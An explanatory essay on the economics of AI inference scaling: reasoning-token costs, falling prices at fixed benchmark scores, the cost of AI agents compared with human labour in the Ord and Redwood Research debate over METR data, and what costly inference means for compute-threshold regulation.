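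Even so, continued progress doesn't refute Ord's claim that more of it would have to come from longer reasoning. The index only records scores, so it can't show whether they rose because developers made models reason for longer, found better reinforcement learning methods or went back to scaling pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but doesn't say how much each contributed. If pre-training is contributing again, Ord was wrong that it had stalled, but his estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning could still be right.

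Token counts are more informative, and some go against Ord's prediction. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 62 points on its index of coding agents, compared with 55 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Astra used a third as many tokens per task, so longer reasoning can't explain its higher score.

It's less clear what does explain it. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra may be a larger model that does more computation for each token. It could also have had more or better reinforcement learning. Ord pointed out in his first essay that comparisons between public models include every improvement a developer made, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

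Astra's brevity may also hurt its performance. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. It may have stopped too early on some tasks.

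## Does longer reasoning make AI more expensive to use?

Providers charge for reasoning tokens at the price of ordinary output, so at unchanged prices a query that triggers more reasoning costs more:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens on Anthropic's platform. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 0.3 cents for input and 0.75 cents for output. If the model generates 15,000 tokens instead, 30 times as many, the output costs 22.5 cents. The total rises about 22-fold, because the input still costs 0.3 cents.

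When the input is long, extra reasoning raises the total cost by an even smaller percentage. If the customer attaches a 100,000-token document, the same extra reasoning raises the total from about 31 cents to 53 cents. AI agents also resend a lot of input, although providers charge much less for text they have recently processed.

Ord compares these recurring costs with the one-off cost of training in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. Leaving out post-training, the total computation for a model over its lifetime is roughly

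(N × D) + (d × N × I)

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D the number of tokens in its training data, d the number of queries it answers and I the number of tokens it generates per query. Ord's rough figures for a model at the level of GPT-4 are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per query. Use then overtakes training after 10 billion queries. If the model generates 30 times as many tokens per query, that happens after about 330 million.

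More training can also make each query more expensive. Developers usually use part of any extra pre-training compute to train a larger model, which needs more computation for every token it generates. Ord calculates that if running the model already dominates its lifetime cost, 10 times as much pre-training roughly triples that cost, while 10 times as many tokens per query multiplies it by nearly 10.

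### Falling prices for old scores, rising prices for new ones

These calculations hold prices and models fixed, but both change quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

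| Benchmark | Annual fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

The overall estimate is a price fall of 5x to 10x a year. The SWE-bench estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase. The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

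Better algorithms appear to make AI about 3x cheaper to run each year. Gundlach and colleagues get this figure from the prices of open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Anyone can run these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. Hardware is the smaller factor, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the current improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year.

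Over the same period, the price of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next record score takes 100 times as much inference, that score costs 10 times as much as the previous record. However, the trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. It also includes the cost of larger models, so longer reasoning accounts for only part of the increase.

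Denain's reply to Ord relies on the first trend. He agrees that a new ability can be expensive when it first appears, but expects the price to fall quickly for several reasons. Developers can train a smaller model on a frontier model's reasoning (distillation). Better software reduces the computation per token, newer chips reduce the cost of computation, and models learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. Together, these changes cut the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath by about two thirds in eight months.

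Epoch AI illustrates the effect with an AI that can perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, initially at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell fivefold a year, it would still cost $2,000 after two years.

Denain doubts that this pace can continue indefinitely. Below some size, a model may not work well as a general agent, however good its training. Distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so measured prices may fall faster than the price of equally dependable work.

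Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index fell by a median of 73x a year. A weighted average was 32,000x, or 27x without the score threshold that o1's very high price distorted. The 5x to 10x range is a more cautious basis for a forecast.

The extra cost is therefore temporary for customers with a fixed job, who can wait for it to get cheaper, but not for those who always want the best model. An AI that first manages a job at 10 times the cost of human labour would reach the human price after a year if prices fell 10-fold annually, or after about 17 months if they fell 5-fold annually.

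### Cost compared with human labour

Higher costs may not be a problem if the AI is also doing more work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord therefore looks at hourly cost, which is what a model costs on a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the number of hours the task would take a person. If horizons and costs both triple, the hourly cost stays the same.

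Ord estimated each model's hourly cost from a chart of the horizons it reaches at different budgets. The chart comes from METR, the research organisation that measures these horizons. He couldn't divide the amount spent on testing by the horizon, because METR deliberately gives models more computation than they need to make sure that their performance has levelled off. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line with the lowest hourly cost that touches its curve, and called the point of contact the model's "sweet spot". Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon.

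The curves eventually flatten. Ord defines a saturation point where a 10% increase in budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. At both the sweet spot and the saturation point, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 at the start of its plateau. o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.

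From this, Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence of hourly costs rising exponentially, and that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend. But the chart covers few models, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR had also based its price estimates for OpenAI's newer models on the price of o1, which was unusually expensive. Ord suspected that the newer models' true costs were several times lower than those estimates. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he described the result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

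In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questions how to interpret rising costs. If one model completes a one-hour task for $4 and its successor completes an eight-hour task for $32, the AI's cost has grown eightfold, but so has the cost of paying an engineer to do the work, from $120 to $960. The cost ratio, the AI's cost divided by the human's, is about 3% in both cases.

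Greenblatt counts progress as inference scaling in the worrying sense only if the AI's cost rises relative to a person's cost for the same task. Such progress must eventually stop being economical because the AI ends up costing more than the person, while progress at a constant cost ratio can continue. He expects each model's cost to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra spending helps less and less. Better models mostly move that point towards longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this shift, with exceptions such as the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the curves he uses to illustrate the idea are based on made-up data.

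Redwood Research later tested it on METR's published runs. For each model, the analysis took successful attempts at tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon, and divided the estimated inference cost by the human cost. The median ratio for frontier models at the time was about 3%, and it hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

Redwood Research also asked how fast horizons would have grown if customers had capped spending at a set fraction of the human cost. For each task length, it multiplied the probability that a model completes the task by the probability that a successful attempt stays under the cap. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both without a cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of the human cost. For an engineer paid $120 an hour, the lowest cap is $3.75 per hour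 of work replaced.

Ord's figures are so much higher, according to the same analysis, because his method divides the maximum budget for any one task by the 50% horizon. METR estimates that horizon from results on tasks of many lengths, and successes on tasks much longer than the horizon push it up. A budget large enough to pay for those successes is far more than the model needs for a typical task at the horizon. GPT-5, for instance, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Redwood Research estimates that a simplified version of his method overstates the median hourly cost by 9x to 64x, depending on the model. An error that varies this much could also create or hide a trend.

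This criticism is convincing. A model that finishes early leaves part of its budget unused, so the budget cap can exceed what a customer spends. But the 3% figure also has problems, because models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length. Redwood Research found ratios below 1 at the 80% horizon too, where models complete most tasks. It also found no upward trend when it included failures, although including them raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3.

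The costs are also estimates. METR's data usually gives only a total token count, so the analysis assumes that half were input and half output. Agents normally use far more input than output, so this assumption would overstate costs. The token prices come from OpenRouter, which listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's price, and some models required substitute prices. Differences in the software that ran the agents add noise. Redwood Research checked its estimates against a few tasks with recorded costs and found them reasonable. These problems affect the 3% figure more than the finding of no trend, unless the errors changed systematically from model to model.

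Customers also have to check which attempts failed. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge and half of them succeed, a success takes two attempts on average and costs 6%. But if a person needs a tenth of the time the task would take them to check each attempt, checking adds another 20%, making it a larger expense than the reasoning tokens.

METR's tasks mostly come from software and related technical work, and other benchmarks show a different pattern. On GPQA, running the best model became more expensive even though the questions don't get longer from year to year, so larger tasks can't explain the increase. The cost started from a low base, since a typical price-efficient model in Gundlach and colleagues' data could run the whole benchmark for about 8 cents. Costs were far higher on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get o3's best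 result, more than most people would charge to solve one.

The comparison is hard to extend to the newest models because METR's tests are nearly too easy for them. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) reports that measurements of the 50% horizon had already become unreliable for this reason. It also reports that AIs can often complete months of expert work when the results are easy to check, and that this takes a lot of inference but still costs much less than having humans do it.

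Total spending can keep rising even if AI stays cheap relative to people. If that relative cost stays constant, a customer who hands over ten times as many jobs will pay ten times as much. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. The figure doesn't separate growth in the amount of work from growth in the cost of each job.

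### What expensive inference would mean for AI governance

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that if developers improve models mostly by using more computation each time they run, the first systems with roughly human-level abilities would spread more slowly. A developer can normally switch the chips it used for training to running copies of the finished model, possibly millions. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. The first such systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they transformed the economy.

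The falling prices that Denain describes would limit this delay. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, they offset a hundredfold cost increase in two to three years. Computing capacity is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, it would take about three years to make up for a hundredfold increase in inference per task.

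Expensive inference could also weaken laws that use training computation to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could use 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds.

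If longer reasoning raised the cost of generating an answer from the normal 0.75 cents to $75, it would be too expensive for everyday use but not for a few important queries. The danger would therefore depend on how someone used a model as well as on the model itself, making it much harder to regulate with a single number.

Ord softened this argument eight months later. His first essay described inference scaling as breaking the strategy of training thresholds, but *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) says that it "complicates" the strategy and that regulators needn't abandon it. The most capable models will probably still be those with the most training, and extra inference often stops helping after a few orders of magnitude. He recommends that regulators test models with generous inference budgets, and notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take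 inference into account.

This assumes that the extra inference happens when customers use the model. Developers can also use long reasoning to produce training data for the next model, which may then give similar answers with less reasoning. That turns a recurring cost back into a one-off one. It would also remove the delay Ord hoped for, and companies could make large advances internally before outsiders saw them.

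In a 2026 analysis, Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from extra tokens in every period and also tested whether inference can replace training. Models with more training computation scored higher at any given token count. According to Ruiloba Portilla, saving one order of magnitude of training computation requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. But the token counts behind this figure, 111,300 and 1.6 million for the same GPQA Diamond score, differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25.

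Both numbers fall within the range of 1 to 2 that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023. Ord's rule of thumb also implies about 1.4, so the exchange rate is no reason to reject his scenario. But scores level off, which is evidence against his scenario, because reasoning tokens can't substitute for training over four orders of magnitude if the benefit ends after one or two.

The substitution may work especially badly on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, one trained with about nine times as much computation as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as fast as the smaller model's as inference increased, but on tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. These rates come from only two effort settings per model, and most of the analysis's training figures for closed models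 are estimates.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should account for the ability that inference can add. His analysis covers only single benchmark runs. It leaves out making repeated attempts and picking the best one, which is how o1 got its highest AIME score.
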